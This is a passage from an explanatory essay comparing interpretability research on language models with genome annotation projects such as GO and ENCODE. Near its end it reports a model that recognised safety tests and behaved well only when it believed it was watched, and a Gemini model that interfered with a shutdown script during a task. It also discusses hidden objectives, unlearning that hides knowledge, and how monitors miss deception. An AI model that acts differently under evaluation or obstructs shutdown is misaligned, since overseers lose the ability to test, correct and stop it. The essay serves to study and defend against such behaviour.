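If the answer did change, the researcher would know that the neuron matters but not exactly what it does. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupted singing at once, but destroying it caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other circuits. In language models, too, later components can partly compensate for the loss of an earlier one, by an amount that varies with the input.

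Testing the neuron on new cases can distinguish between rival explanations of what it does. If it supplies the name John, it should also be active when someone asks which English king agreed to Magna Carta. If it responds to Gospel writers, it should be active for a question about Luke. Researchers can learn something from either result if they write down both predictions before running the model.

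Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions of neurons in a similar way. They used the descriptions to write new text, some of which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is better evidence than a list of existing examples because it tests the descriptions on text that wasn't used to write them. But it only shows that a description captures one way to make a neuron fire, and the neuron may have others.

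### What a good label score means

Researchers can't examine millions of features by hand, so they have language models write the labels and score them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three ways to score a label:

- Simulation: a language model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature will fire on each token, and the score is the correlation with its real activity.
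- Detection: the language model picks out the passages that contain tokens on which the feature fires.
- Fuzzing: the language model sees passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marks are on the tokens that make the feature fire.

All of these scores concern when a feature fires, so a label can score well and still be wrong about what the feature contributes. The description of the John neuron may be an example.

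The choice of comparison text also matters. Tigges and colleagues report that a language model given a neuron's description could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Suppose the neuron activates on 1% of passages and the language model is equally accurate on both kinds of text. Out of 10,000 passages, it would pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but it would also wrongly pick 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 16% of its picks would be right. Random text is also an easy comparison, because a vague label such as "cities" would distinguish text that activates a San Francisco feature from most random passages.

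Tigges and colleagues also used an intervention to test neuron descriptions. They switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse. Then they had a language model estimate from the description alone how strongly the neuron would have fired on each token, and used those estimates in place of the real activity. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The result applies to strong firings, where the descriptions work best. It is still more informative than a detection score, because a description can't stand in for the neuron unless it is fairly precise about when and how strongly the neuron fires.

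### Networks that have learned nothing

Replacing a neural network's weights with random numbers is the counterpart of the random-DNA control that Sean Eddy proposed for ENCODE, and it is much easier to run.

Heap and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the trained models and on several randomised versions, including one with the model's weights from before training. They then had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest.

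A random network can produce features that are easy to label because it still receives real text. Suppose the input is **x** = *D***z**, where **z** is a list of concepts, few of them active at once, and *D* gives each concept a direction. If a layer multiplies **x** by random weights *W*, the result is (*WD*)**z**. The same few concepts are active, and only their directions have changed. Real networks also contain steps other than multiplication, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that a random network can preserve this structure and perhaps sharpen it. As a control, they destroyed the structure of the text by giving each word a new random code every time it appeared. The label scores then fell to near chance.

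The trained and random networks did differ in a way the scores didn't capture. In a trained network, features in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random networks still fired on only one or a few. So a high label score shows that a feature follows some pattern in the text, but not that the network learned the pattern or uses it.

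Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They first tested four autoencoder designs on synthetic data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When every direction was equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them, but another design closely matched only 3, even though its reconstructions accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the data. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs 7–9%. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, especially the rare ones.

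On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose features they had partly fixed at random values. The two did about equally well on label scores (0.90 for ordinary, 0.87 for partly random), on predicting a concept from a single feature (0.72 and 0.69), and on editing one fact about a subject while leaving others alone (0.72 and 0.73).

These results are less damaging than they look. The closest matches came mainly from a version whose directions could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to the random starting direction stayed at or above 0.8. That leaves plenty of room to learn, because such a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to any target at right angles to its starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Fixing the directions completely lowered the editing score to 0.57–0.62. When the pattern of inputs that each feature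 responds to was fixed instead, only about 30% of the features had label scores above 0.7.

But predicting a concept from a single feature worked almost as well even with completely fixed directions. In one comparison, both versions scored 0.70, where guessing would score 0.50. An autoencoder with 73,728 features will contain some that track a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

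Autoencoders also learn different features from one training run to the next, as Paulo and Belrose reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). Hu and colleagues cite 2026 research that found that individual features changed between runs, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Similarly, a map of a city could use axes running north and east, or axes running north-east and north-west. Both pairs describe the same flat surface, though they have no axis in common. If features behave like this, a list of them partly reflects chance in the autoencoder's training. Neurons don't have this problem within a given model, because anyone who opens the model's file finds the same ones.

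### Causal roles and selected effects in a network

The distinction between causal-role and selected-effect function also applies to neural networks, and causal role carries over directly. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) follows the philosophy of science in defining a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, what they do and how they are organised. For example, a component's causal role might be to supply the name John when the model recalls a fact. Knowing that a component fires on text about bridges doesn't tell us its causal role, and is closer to knowing one of ENCODE's biochemical signatures.

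The selected-effect definition of function needs more adjustment to fit neural networks, because networks don't reproduce. But training repeatedly changes the weights to lower the loss, so one could say a part has a selected-effect function if training strengthened it because one of its effects lowered the loss. Biologists have to reconstruct the equivalent history from living species. For networks, researchers can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value during training, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out.

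Such records would allow a fairly direct test. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the weights θ to θ − η∇*L*, where the gradient ∇*L* gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss *L*, and η is the step size. If the steps are small, each one lowers the loss by about η‖∇*L*‖². This is a sum over all the weights, so a researcher can work out how much of the improvement came from changes to one neuron's weights. The gradient is also an average over training examples, so the researcher can see which text caused those changes. If most of the change to the John neuron's weights came from passages where the next word was "John", training probably shaped the neuron to supply that name.

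Large models use more complicated update rules, and developers usually save only occasional checkpoints. A more practical test would be to switch the neuron off in each checkpoint and look for when the loss begins to depend on it.

The test should also give a clear negative result in some cases. Heap and colleagues found features with good labels in networks before any training, so training can't have produced them. If a feature in a trained model closely matches one in the untrained model, the researcher should suspect that it comes from the text and the random starting weights.

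Other cases are harder. Training changes a network to lower the loss, so it may leave in place a part that has no effect on the loss. A part may also have lowered the loss early in training and become redundant when a better one formed, like the vestigial structures that Saphra warned about. Training would then have selected for the part even though it has no present use. Doolittle and Brunet's criteria for DNA exclude such cases by requiring a current benefit as well as a history of selection.

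Deciding what training selects is also difficult. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, began by treating circuits as competing "units of selection" but came to think that this assumed an answer to the hardest question, where one circuit ends and another begins. The predictions depend heavily on the answer. Autoencoder features have a similar problem. To follow one through training, a researcher would probably have to train a new autoencoder for each checkpoint, and the features might differ between runs for reasons unrelated to the network. A neuron stays in the same place throughout training, so Cammarata could watch neurons grow.

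A model's history may also have more than one stage. Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set for particular behaviour. In Part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap examined models fine-tuned to have hidden unwanted behaviours and found that fine-tuning reuses what neurons already did. The original training may have shaped a reused neuron for something harmless, while its causal role now includes the unwanted behaviour. Anyone checking whether a model is safe needs to know the neuron's present causal role.

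### Do researchers need a stricter standard?

Hu and colleagues think that interpretability has good tools for observing networks but no agreed way to get from observations to mechanisms. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, had already noted part of the gap, that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. Hu and colleagues propose that researchers ask how far a result depends on the method of measurement, and then work through five further questions:

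1. Is the neuron, feature or circuit the right unit for explaining this behaviour?
2. Does the network use the information that the unit carries?
3. What operation does the unit perform?
4. How do units with different roles depend on each other?
5. What stays the same across training runs, models or conditions?

They illustrate the question about dependence with an experiment on mice. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, both halves of its brain show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half, the activity there soon recovered, but when they silenced both halves, it did not recover in time. Each half could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which no experiment on one half alone could have shown. The question about what stays the same has a partial answer for language models. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the overall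 method a circuit used remained fairly consistent across training and model size, even though the components carrying it out changed. If that is common, knowledge of circuits may carry over to the next model better than a list of labelled neurons would.

The proposal would make published claims easier to compare, because a paper could state which of the questions it had answered. But it sets no thresholds, and Hu and colleagues accept that a single study may address only some of the questions, so two laboratories could follow it and still report very different percentages of understood neurons. Biologists have reported similarly different percentages for yeast genes, even though they shared a vocabulary and recorded the evidence for each annotation.

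Other researchers doubt that much depends on the definitions. Cammarata thinks that what counts as "one thing" matters little in interpretability, and cares more about why different things share a neuron. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without deciding what a function is. They could use these neurons to steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Lindsey's priorities for Anthropic's team, such as monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words, don't require a complete list of parts.

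This is a good defence of tools whose results people can check directly. If a neuron detects harmful text, a researcher can measure how often it is right on examples with known answers. The defence is weaker when the safety claim is about what happens inside the model. Shone and Dunlap also studied models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The models did worse on tests of that knowledge, but most of the unlearning methods appeared to have hidden it instead of removing it. A developer who looked only at the test scores could have concluded that the knowledge was gone. To tell whether it was hidden or removed, Shone and Dunlap had to work out how the training had lowered the scores, which required evidence about what particular neurons were doing.

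## What did the large annotation projects deliver?

Since the late 1990s, geneticists have had several institutions that keep a common record of what the parts of genomes do. Interpretability researchers have no equivalent for neural networks. Two of the genetics institutions, the Gene Ontology (GO) Consortium and ENCODE, built public catalogues that thousands of biologists use, although neither has finished explaining a genome. The shared materials, data and rules from such projects have been more widely useful than their explanations of particular genes.

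### How a published experiment becomes a GO annotation

GO relies on curators, who are biologists trained to organise data. A curator reads a paper about an experiment on a gene and links the gene to the GO term that fits the result. The curator also records the paper and an evidence code, a short label for the type of evidence. One code means researchers measured an activity directly, and another means they inferred it from what went wrong in a mutant. The code IEA ("inferred from electronic annotation") marks an annotation that a computer made. Users can filter out any type of evidence they distrust.

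*The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* counts about 1.14 million experimentally supported annotations, drawn from more than 185,000 papers. These are raw material more than a finished description. Feuermann and colleagues explain that each annotation covers what a single paper demonstrated, so it often reflects the details of the experiment more than the gene's underlying role. Several annotations may repeat the same finding in different terms, and many human genes have had no direct experiment.

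In a second stage, curators therefore review a whole family of related genes together:

1. They start from a family tree of the genes, which covers many species, and mark on it every function that experiments have established.
2. They choose a small set of terms that captures those functions without repetition.
3. They work out the simplest history that fits the evidence, deciding on which branch each function first appeared and which later branches lost it.
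4. Each present-day gene then inherits the functions of its ancestors, except those that its own branch lost.

The family of the human gene *ATG7* shows why losses matter. Bacterial genes and some others in the family have an activity involving sulphur, so the curators assigned it to the common ancestor. The human gene *MOCS3* still has it. On the branch leading to *ATG7*, they recorded that the genes had lost this activity and gained two new ones. Earlier methods looked for a function that fitted every member of a family, so they assigned none to the ten human genes in this one, which do different things.

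Feuermann and colleagues applied the procedure to 6,333 family trees. The result, which they call a draft human "functionome", assigns at least one reviewed functional characteristic to 17,079 of 20,851 protein-coding genes, or 82%. Experimental evidence alone covers 68%, so the family trees add about 14 percentage points, or some 2,900 genes. The looser counts of 2001 gave 40% and 58%.

About 62% of the functionome's 68,667 annotations have no direct experimental evidence from the human gene. Mouse data support around 60% of all the annotations, and data from the bacterium *E. coli*, whose lineage separated from ours about four billion years ago, support 3%. Feuermann and colleagues estimate that 90–97% of the 43,206 annotations that were new to human genes are reliable, which still implies that about 1,300 to 4,300 are wrong.

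The second version of the functionome raised coverage to 84% in 2025, but only 47% of genes had all three types of GO term. Coverage is also lower outside the best-studied animals. It averages 78% in vertebrates, 49% in bacteria and 43% in plants.

Curators have begun to join separate annotations into models of pathways, which record how one gene product's activity affects the next. These models are closer to circuits than to labels, and they are much rarer than individual annotations. By July 2025, GO had 907 human models involving 1,606 gene products, equivalent to about 8% of human protein-coding genes. Building the models exposes gaps that a list of labels would hide. In some pathways, biologists know that a chemical step happens but not which protein carries it out.

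Much of the consortium's work is maintenance. In about three years, curators added 768 terms and retired 4,173, leaving 39,906. Some of the retired terms described what happens when a gene fails, not what it normally does. Others were too vague, such as several that recorded only that a protein binds to a particular kind of tagged histone. Curators re-examined more than 2,000 annotations to replace these with terms that distinguish proteins that add a tag from those that recognise or remove it.

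### ENCODE from a pilot to 2.37 million candidates

GO's curators collect other people's findings, whereas ENCODE paid laboratories to make new measurements in a coordinated way. Feingold's *History of the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE) Project* traces the idea to a disagreement in 2001 over how many protein-coding genes humans have, with estimates ranging from 30,000 to 120,000. Geneticists proposed to settle it by trying every available method on 1% of the genome and extrapolating. By NHGRI's 2002 planning workshop, they had widened the aim to all functional elements.

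The pilot started with $12 million, as Pray reported in *Post-genome project launches*. Its organisers chose half of the 30 million bases by hand from regions that biologists already knew well, which let them check the methods against known answers. They picked the other half at random from regions with differing densities of genes and conserved DNA, which made it safer to generalise from the results.

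| Phase | Years | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 2003–2007 | Many methods tried on 1% of the genome |
| ENCODE 2 | 2007–2012 | Measurements across the whole genome, mostly in cell lines |
| ENCODE 3 | 2012–2017 | More human and mouse tissues, and a registry of candidate regulatory elements |
| ENCODE 4 | 2017–2022 | Experiments to test what the candidates do |

The expansion from 1% to the whole genome depended on technology the consortium had not planned for. Machines that read millions of short pieces of DNA at once were on the market by 2007, and nearly all of ENCODE's assays came to use them. NHGRI still considered the expansion risky enough to fund several groups working on similar approaches. By 2012, NHGRI had spent about $288 million on ENCODE, including related technology and parallel projects on other animals.

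Much of the money went into making results comparable. Laboratories worked on common cell lines and antibodies, and a data centre processed their results with the same software and flagged faults, such as a missing repeat experiment or too little sequence data. *Big data and deep learning for RNA biology* (Hwang, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with the Gene Expression Omnibus, a far larger public archive where submitters are mainly responsible for quality and inconsistent descriptions make it hard to sort experiments automatically. Hwang and colleagues count 23,521 experiments in ENCODE's database and consider it an essential source for training neural networks on genomic data.

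The registry lists candidate regulatory elements, chosen for signs such as open chromatin and histone marks. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* listed 926,535 human candidates in 2020, covering 7.9% of the genome. *An expanded registry of candidate cis-regulatory elements* (2026) lists 2.37 million.

ENCODE 4 put much more effort into testing candidates than earlier phases did. NHGRI's *The Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)* lists eight centres for this work, as many as for mapping. In one common test, researchers place a candidate beside a gene whose output is easy to measure and see whether the output rises or falls. In another, they alter the candidate in its normal place in the genome. Researchers have now run such tests on more than 90% of the human candidates.

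That figure doesn't mean that biologists know what 90% of them do. *modENCODE and the Elaboration of Functional Genomic Methodology* warns that a piece of DNA may behave differently in a test than in its usual place. Its role can also depend on the type of cell. The 2026 registry includes elements that increase a gene's activity in one cell type and reduce it in another.

This dependence on context meant that the catalogue could never be strictly complete. ENCODE's founders recognised that a full list would require studying every cell type at every stage of development. Feingold, who helped to manage the programme at NHGRI, writes that completeness gradually became a practical question because the conditions under which the genome works seemed unbounded. The consortium focused instead on being useful. NHGRI stopped funding new phases in 2022, although it acknowledged that much work remained.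 Results from the wider effort continue to appear. *An encyclopedia of human enhancer-gene regulatory interactions* (2026) maps more than 92 million interactions between enhancers, a kind of regulatory element, and the genes they control, across 1,458 samples.

ENCODE's main successor, the Impact of Genomic Variation on Function (IGVF) consortium, started in 2021 with about $185 million over five years for 25 awards, according to NHGRI's *NIH providing $185 million for research to advance understanding* (2021). Its members change DNA systematically and measure the consequences. The IGVF Consortium's *Impact of Genomic Variation on Function* describes the main product as a catalogue of the effects of genetic variants, supported by models that predict those effects. IGVF's work is therefore closer to prediction than ENCODE's maps were.

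In October 2026 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) invited applications for more IGVF centres, with a deadline of 14 December:

- NIH's *Systematic Characterization of Genomic Variation to Assess Effects of Individual Variants* (2026) has $15 million for about five centres that will run experiments.
- NIH's *IGVF Data and Coordinating Center* (2026) has $6 million for about two awards.
- NIH's *Computational Modeling and Analysis of the Impact of Genomic Variation on Function* (2026) has $5 million for about five centres.

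NIH (2026) also invited proposals to study how variants interact with each other or with the environment. The three listed sums total $26 million. If they are yearly budgets, that is less than the first round's average of $37 million a year, although the fourth call will add to the total.

### Which products did other biologists use?

The thale cress programme allows an unusually direct comparison between shared resources and studies of particular genes, because it funded both at the same time. About 21% of its awards in the first five years went to developing resources, 9% to databases and other core services, and 70% to research on gene functions and processes. The North American Arabidopsis Steering Committee reported in 2005 that the mutant collections and the full-length gene copies, or clones, had been of "remarkable utility". The clones covered 70% of known genes. Studies of single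 gene families had generally had less impact, with some notable exceptions.

The people who made this assessment were insiders, including Joseph Ecker, whose laboratory had built one of the largest mutant collections. But more than 580 researchers had answered a survey beforehand, so the assessment probably reflects wider opinion. However, a survey of users favours things that everyone can use. A study of one gene family will interest few laboratories, even though it may be the only work that explains those genes.

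Researchers outside the ENCODE consortium took time to start using its data. Feingold counts 289 papers by outsiders that had used the project's data or tools by November 2012, nine years after the launch, compared with 421 papers by the consortium. Outsiders overtook the consortium in 2013 and had published almost 2,300 such papers by August 2018, about a thousand of them on human disease. The true number may be higher, because many users don't name their source. We can't tell from these counts what the same researchers would have discovered without ENCODE.

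A map of candidates did contribute to one treatment, Casgevy, which British and American regulators approved for sickle cell disease in late 2023. People with the disease tend to do better if they keep producing fetal haemoglobin, which a protein called BCL11A normally helps to switch off. Immune cells and the brain also use BCL11A, so disabling its gene everywhere would be risky. Earlier genetic studies had linked high fetal haemoglobin to a region inside the gene, and ENCODE data helped researchers narrow that region down to an enhancer that works specifically in the red blood cell lineage. Casgevy disrupts this enhancer in patients' blood stem cells.

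Geneticists have also extended the idea of a shared mutant collection to mammals. The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, founded in 2011, aims to disable every protein-coding gene in mice and put each knockout through the same tests, so that genes can be compared. It publishes results even when a mouse looks normal. In 2016 it reported that 410 of its first 1,751 knockouts were lethal. By the mid-2020s, after more than a decade of work, it had tested more than 8,000 genes, less than half the total. NHGRI has since planned a similar catalogue for human cells, called MorPhiC, which aims in the long term to record what happens when each human gene is disabled.

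### Blind tests of predicted functions

Computer scientists have long tried to predict a protein's function from its sequence, and they test their methods in a recurring contest called the Critical Assessment of Function Annotation (CAFA). The organisers publish the sequences of many proteins whose functions are not yet known from experiments. Teams predict GO terms for each protein and give each term a confidence between 0 and 1. After the deadline, the organisers wait several months while biologists publish new experiments and curators turn the results into annotations. The proteins that gain experimental annotations in that time become the test set, so no team could have seen the answers before submitting.

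The main score combines two quantities. For a confidence threshold *t*, precision *p*(*t*) is the share of predicted terms that turn out to be right, and recall *r*(*t*) is the share of the right terms that the method predicted. The score is the best balance of the two at any threshold:

*F*max = max over *t* of 2*p*(*t*)*r*(*t*) / (*p*(*t*) + *r*(*t*))

A method that is right in 60% of its predictions and finds half of the true terms scores about 0.55. The first contest, held in 2010 and 2011, tested 54 methods on 866 proteins. The best methods clearly beat the simple approach of copying annotations from similar sequences, but still made many mistakes.

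The newest prediction methods have not removed the need for experiments. The latest contest attracted a record number of teams, many using deep learning, but the curators judged that the predictions were not precise enough for GO, so *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* leaves them out.

CAFA counts a correct prediction as wrong if nobody has yet tested it, so the scores may understate how good the methods are. The test set also leans towards functions that biologists found interesting or easy to study during those months. Still, all teams take the same test and can't choose examples that suit them. CAFA could not exist without GO, which provides a common vocabulary for predictions and curators to record the new results.

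### Slow papers, copied errors and lost grants

Some biologists objected to ENCODE on principle, even before the dispute over the 80% claim. They thought individual researchers would have spent the money better than large consortia. NHGRI replied that scattered projects would not have produced comparable data. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has tested them by running a similar project without a consortium.

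Feingold also acknowledges that hundreds of investigators had to agree on joint papers, which took from one to more than two years to write. Some members had to hold back their own papers in the meantime, which could hurt those early in their careers. In its second phase, ENCODE also asked outsiders to wait up to nine months before publishing on newly released data, but it dropped that rule in the third phase.

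Annotation projects can spread errors. A program may give a newly sequenced gene the label of its closest match, and another program may later copy that label to a third gene. If each copy introduces an error 5% of the time, about 77% of labels will still be right after five copies (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). In 2009 Alexandra Schnoes, Patricia Babbitt and colleagues checked the labels for 37 well-understood enzyme families in four public databases. Swiss-Prot, where curators review entries by hand, had almost no errors in most of the families. In the other three databases, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across six larger groups of enzymes.

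GO's main safeguard is that users can trace each functionome annotation back to an experiment. Its curators have also tested language models as assistants. Some of the definitions the models wrote for new terms were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. They are now evaluating a newer system that combines a language model with software for checking changes to the vocabulary.

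Catalogues need money for as long as people use them, and funders often prefer new projects. The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR), the main database for thale cress, opened in 1999. *Celebrating 25 years of The Arabidopsis Information Resource* reports that federal support declined until the database faced closure. In 2013 its remaining staff founded a non-profit organisation and began to rely on user subscriptions. By its own account TAIR has thrived, and in 2023 it had over 40,000 registered users and more than three million page views a month. But the annotation of thale cress has slowed. The *PlantConnectome* paper reports far fewer new GO terms for the plant in 2023 than in 2008. This slowdown began before 2013, so the switch to subscriptions can't be the only cause.

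Other databases are still vulnerable to funding cuts. FlyBase, which serves fruit fly researchers, asked its users for money in 2025 after the US government cancelled a Harvard grant that supported it. That September, NHGRI's *Genomic Community Resources U24 Program* (2025) proposed continuing a long-running fund for databases and other shared resources, provided their content was reusable and royalty-free.

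Some knowledge never reaches a database. The North American Arabidopsis Steering Committee found that the thale cress programme had clear rules for depositing seeds and sequences but not other kinds of data, so much information that could have improved the genome's annotation stayed outside the shared resources. The committee recommended naming a repository and a release date for every product of a grant.

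### What exists for neural networks

The nearest counterparts to the mutant collections are open sets of trained sparse autoencoders. Training them takes a great deal of computing, but anyone can reuse the results. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, has more than 400 autoencoders covering every layer of two of Google's open Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. The project used more than a fifth as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The autoencoders have over 30 million features, but many overlap because the researchers trained several autoencoders of different sizes on the same parts of a model.

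A group at Fudan University released 256 autoencoders for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in the same year. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, covering the Gemma 3 family up to its largest model, which has 27 billion weights.

Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin started in 2023, makes such collections easy to browse. Each feature's page shows the text on which it fires most strongly, an automatically generated label and the words it makes more likely. Visitors can amplify a feature and see how the model's answers change. The site hosts autoencoders from several laboratories, and its operators made the code public in 2025. It relies largely on philanthropic grants.

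In 2024 the non-profit laboratory Transluce published automated descriptions of all of the roughly 459,000 neurons in the main processing blocks of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By share covered, this is already better than GO, which took about 25 years to reach 82% of human genes. But the descriptions would count as electronic annotations in GO, and a high score for a description is weak evidence that the network uses what it describes. A fair comparison would use the share of neurons whose descriptions are supported by an intervention, but no public catalogue reports that share for a whole model.

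University researchers can use shared computing through the National Deep Inference Fabric, based at Northeastern University. It runs their experiments, such as switching off some neurons and recording the effect, on open models too large for most university laboratories to run. The US National Science Foundation announced $9 million for the project in 2024. IGVF's first five years cost about twenty times as much. However, public grants are a poor guide to total spending on interpretability because AI companies do much of the research with their own money.

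These resources supply materials and data, but they lack several things that made the biological catalogues trustworthy. Researchers can compare autoencoders on common benchmarks such as SAEBench, released in 2025, but they have no agreed equivalent of evidence codes for individual labels. A code could record whether a description is based on the text that activates a neuron, on what the neuron adds to the output, or on an intervention. Users could then see that the description of the John neuron is based only on the text that activates it.

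Nobody has the job of correcting labels across the public catalogues either. A curator would withdraw wrong descriptions, merge duplicates and check that similar features have consistent names, as GO's curators do when they retire terms. Hand curation is harder to justify for a network because people may soon stop using the network. TAIR's curators have worked on the same plant for more than 25 years, while Google released Gemma 3 about nine months after Gemma 2. Automated curation would take less work, but GO's experience suggests that experts would still need to check a sample of the results.

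Interpretability researchers have held a few blind tests. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. This was a fair test of whether people could audit that model, but the successful teams could also study its training data and behaviour, so the test did not show how much it helped to know what the model's parts do.

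A regular contest could test that knowledge directly. Organisers could choose neurons in an open model and ask teams to predict how switching each one off would change the model's answers to unseen questions. They could then run the experiments themselves in a few days, whereas CAFA's organisers wait months for biologists to supply the answers.

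## What have interpretability researchers forecast, and how far have they got?

The heads of two AI companies have named future years by which they expect researchers to understand neural networks far better than they do now. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to understand whole models. When leading models misbehaved seriously in 2026, people found out from transcripts and outside tests.

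### What each forecast requires

Amodei's April 2025 essay gives two dates. The earlier is 2027, Anthropic's target for reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". The essay doesn't define "reliably", "most" or "problems", and "by 2027" could mean by the start of that year or by its end.

The later date is Amodei's own forecast. He would "bet strongly" that within 5–10 years, that is, between April 2030 and April 2035, interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. The essay describes a check-up that would very probably find many kinds of fault in a leading model, such as a tendency to lie, to seek power or to give in to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Developers would repeat it after further training, as a doctor repeats an MRI scan after treating a patient. The forecast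 doesn't require anyone to understand the whole network, just as a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how the brain works. Amodei also feared that the tool would come too late, because AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027.

Eric Ho of Goodfire predicted on the Sequoia Capital podcast that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out", and told the hosts to hold him to it. He was answering the last question, in which host Sonya Huang asked whether researchers would ever feel that they "confidently understand the features, the circuits, the patterns, the weights" of a neural network, and in what year. Ho thought they would, though perhaps in other terms, because they might first need a new idea of what a network's units of computation are. A feeling of confidence is a very loose criterion, and the exchange was lighthearted.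 Ho had just joked about looking back in 2035 on how wrong his predictions were, and Huang teased him that 2028 was just in time for Goodfire's next round of funding.

Ho made another prediction that would be easier to check. He guessed that within "a few years" a court would call him, or perhaps another expert, to explain why a model had done something.

Forecasts also change when other people repeat them. In the podcast's introduction, Huang says Ho predicts that "we'll fully decode neural nets by 2028", which leaves out his doubt about the units. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites Amodei for the statement that AI companies project it "could take 5–10 years to reliably understand model internals". Amodei was making his own bet about a diagnostic tool, so anyone who scored the memo's version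 in 2035 could fault him for a prediction he didn't make.

By contrast, Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. He saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level or superhuman ones. His view had shifted from a low chance that interpretability would be an "incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal".

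Nanda's more modest hope is that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should help people manage, provided other safeguards cover what is missed. Suppose a dangerous plan involves one telltale concept. A monitor that met this standard would notice a single use of it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the model used the concept three times and the monitor's lapses were independent, the probability of noticing at least one use would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.1³), or about 0.90. Further uses would hardly raise it, because the monitor would miss 10% of concepts every time.

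### Why Google DeepMind's team changed its aim

The team announced its change of aim at the end of November 2025. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) traces the change partly to the team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. For the first half of that year, the researchers tried to make autoencoders rebuild a model's activity more accurately from a few features. Nanda doesn't think he learned much from this. The scores could improve, but nobody knew how much a given amount of remaining error mattered for anything researchers wanted to do.

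The team then began working on tasks with measurable results and comparing autoencoders with simpler methods. One such method, the linear probe, computes **w**·**x** + *b* from the network's activity **x** and classifies a concept as present when the result is above zero. Researchers fit **w** and *b* to labelled examples. Another method, the steering vector, is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activity to change the model's behaviour. Autoencoders did worse than these methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, but they did well when researchers didn't know what was happening and needed ideas they would not have thought of themselves.

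One of Nanda's main examples comes from Anthropic. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of the company's tests for it, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's internal activity, **x**, on a prompt that described a test and on another that described a real user. They then subtracted a multiple of the difference, **v** = **x**(test) − **x**(user), from the model's activity while it repeated the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

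This made a real contribution to the safety checks on a leading model without a map of the model's parts. The 8% is hard to interpret, though, because the vector **v** contains everything that differs between the two prompts, and pushing a network's activity away from its usual patterns can itself cause odd behaviour. One way to separate these effects is to subtract random vectors of the same size and measure how much the behaviour changes.

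Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside the network. Nanda told Wiblin about a test in which a Gemini model, while solving maths problems, interfered with a script that would have shut it down, which looked like resistance to human control. A colleague read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was trying to finish the problems, as instructed. When the researchers told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the resistance fell to zero. Nanda called the outcome "slightly embarrassing" for the more elaborate techniques.

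Nanda has also argued that interpretability won't find deception reliably. Current tools miss some of what a network represents, and researchers have no known correct answers against which to check their explanations. Networks also seem to contain many half-learned rules and special cases, besides the tidy mechanisms used as examples. The hardest problem is showing that a model has no deceptive circuit, because one may be in a part that nobody has explained. Nobody knows whether explaining 90% of a model would be enough to rule this out, or whether it would take 99.99%.

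He thinks behavioural tests have equally serious problems, so he recommends using both. Suppose behavioural tests catch 80% of deceptive models, and an interpretability check catches half of the rest. Together they miss 10%, compared with 20% for the tests alone. The interpretability check helps only if it catches models that the tests miss, rather than just the same clumsy deceivers.

### The case for still trying to understand everything

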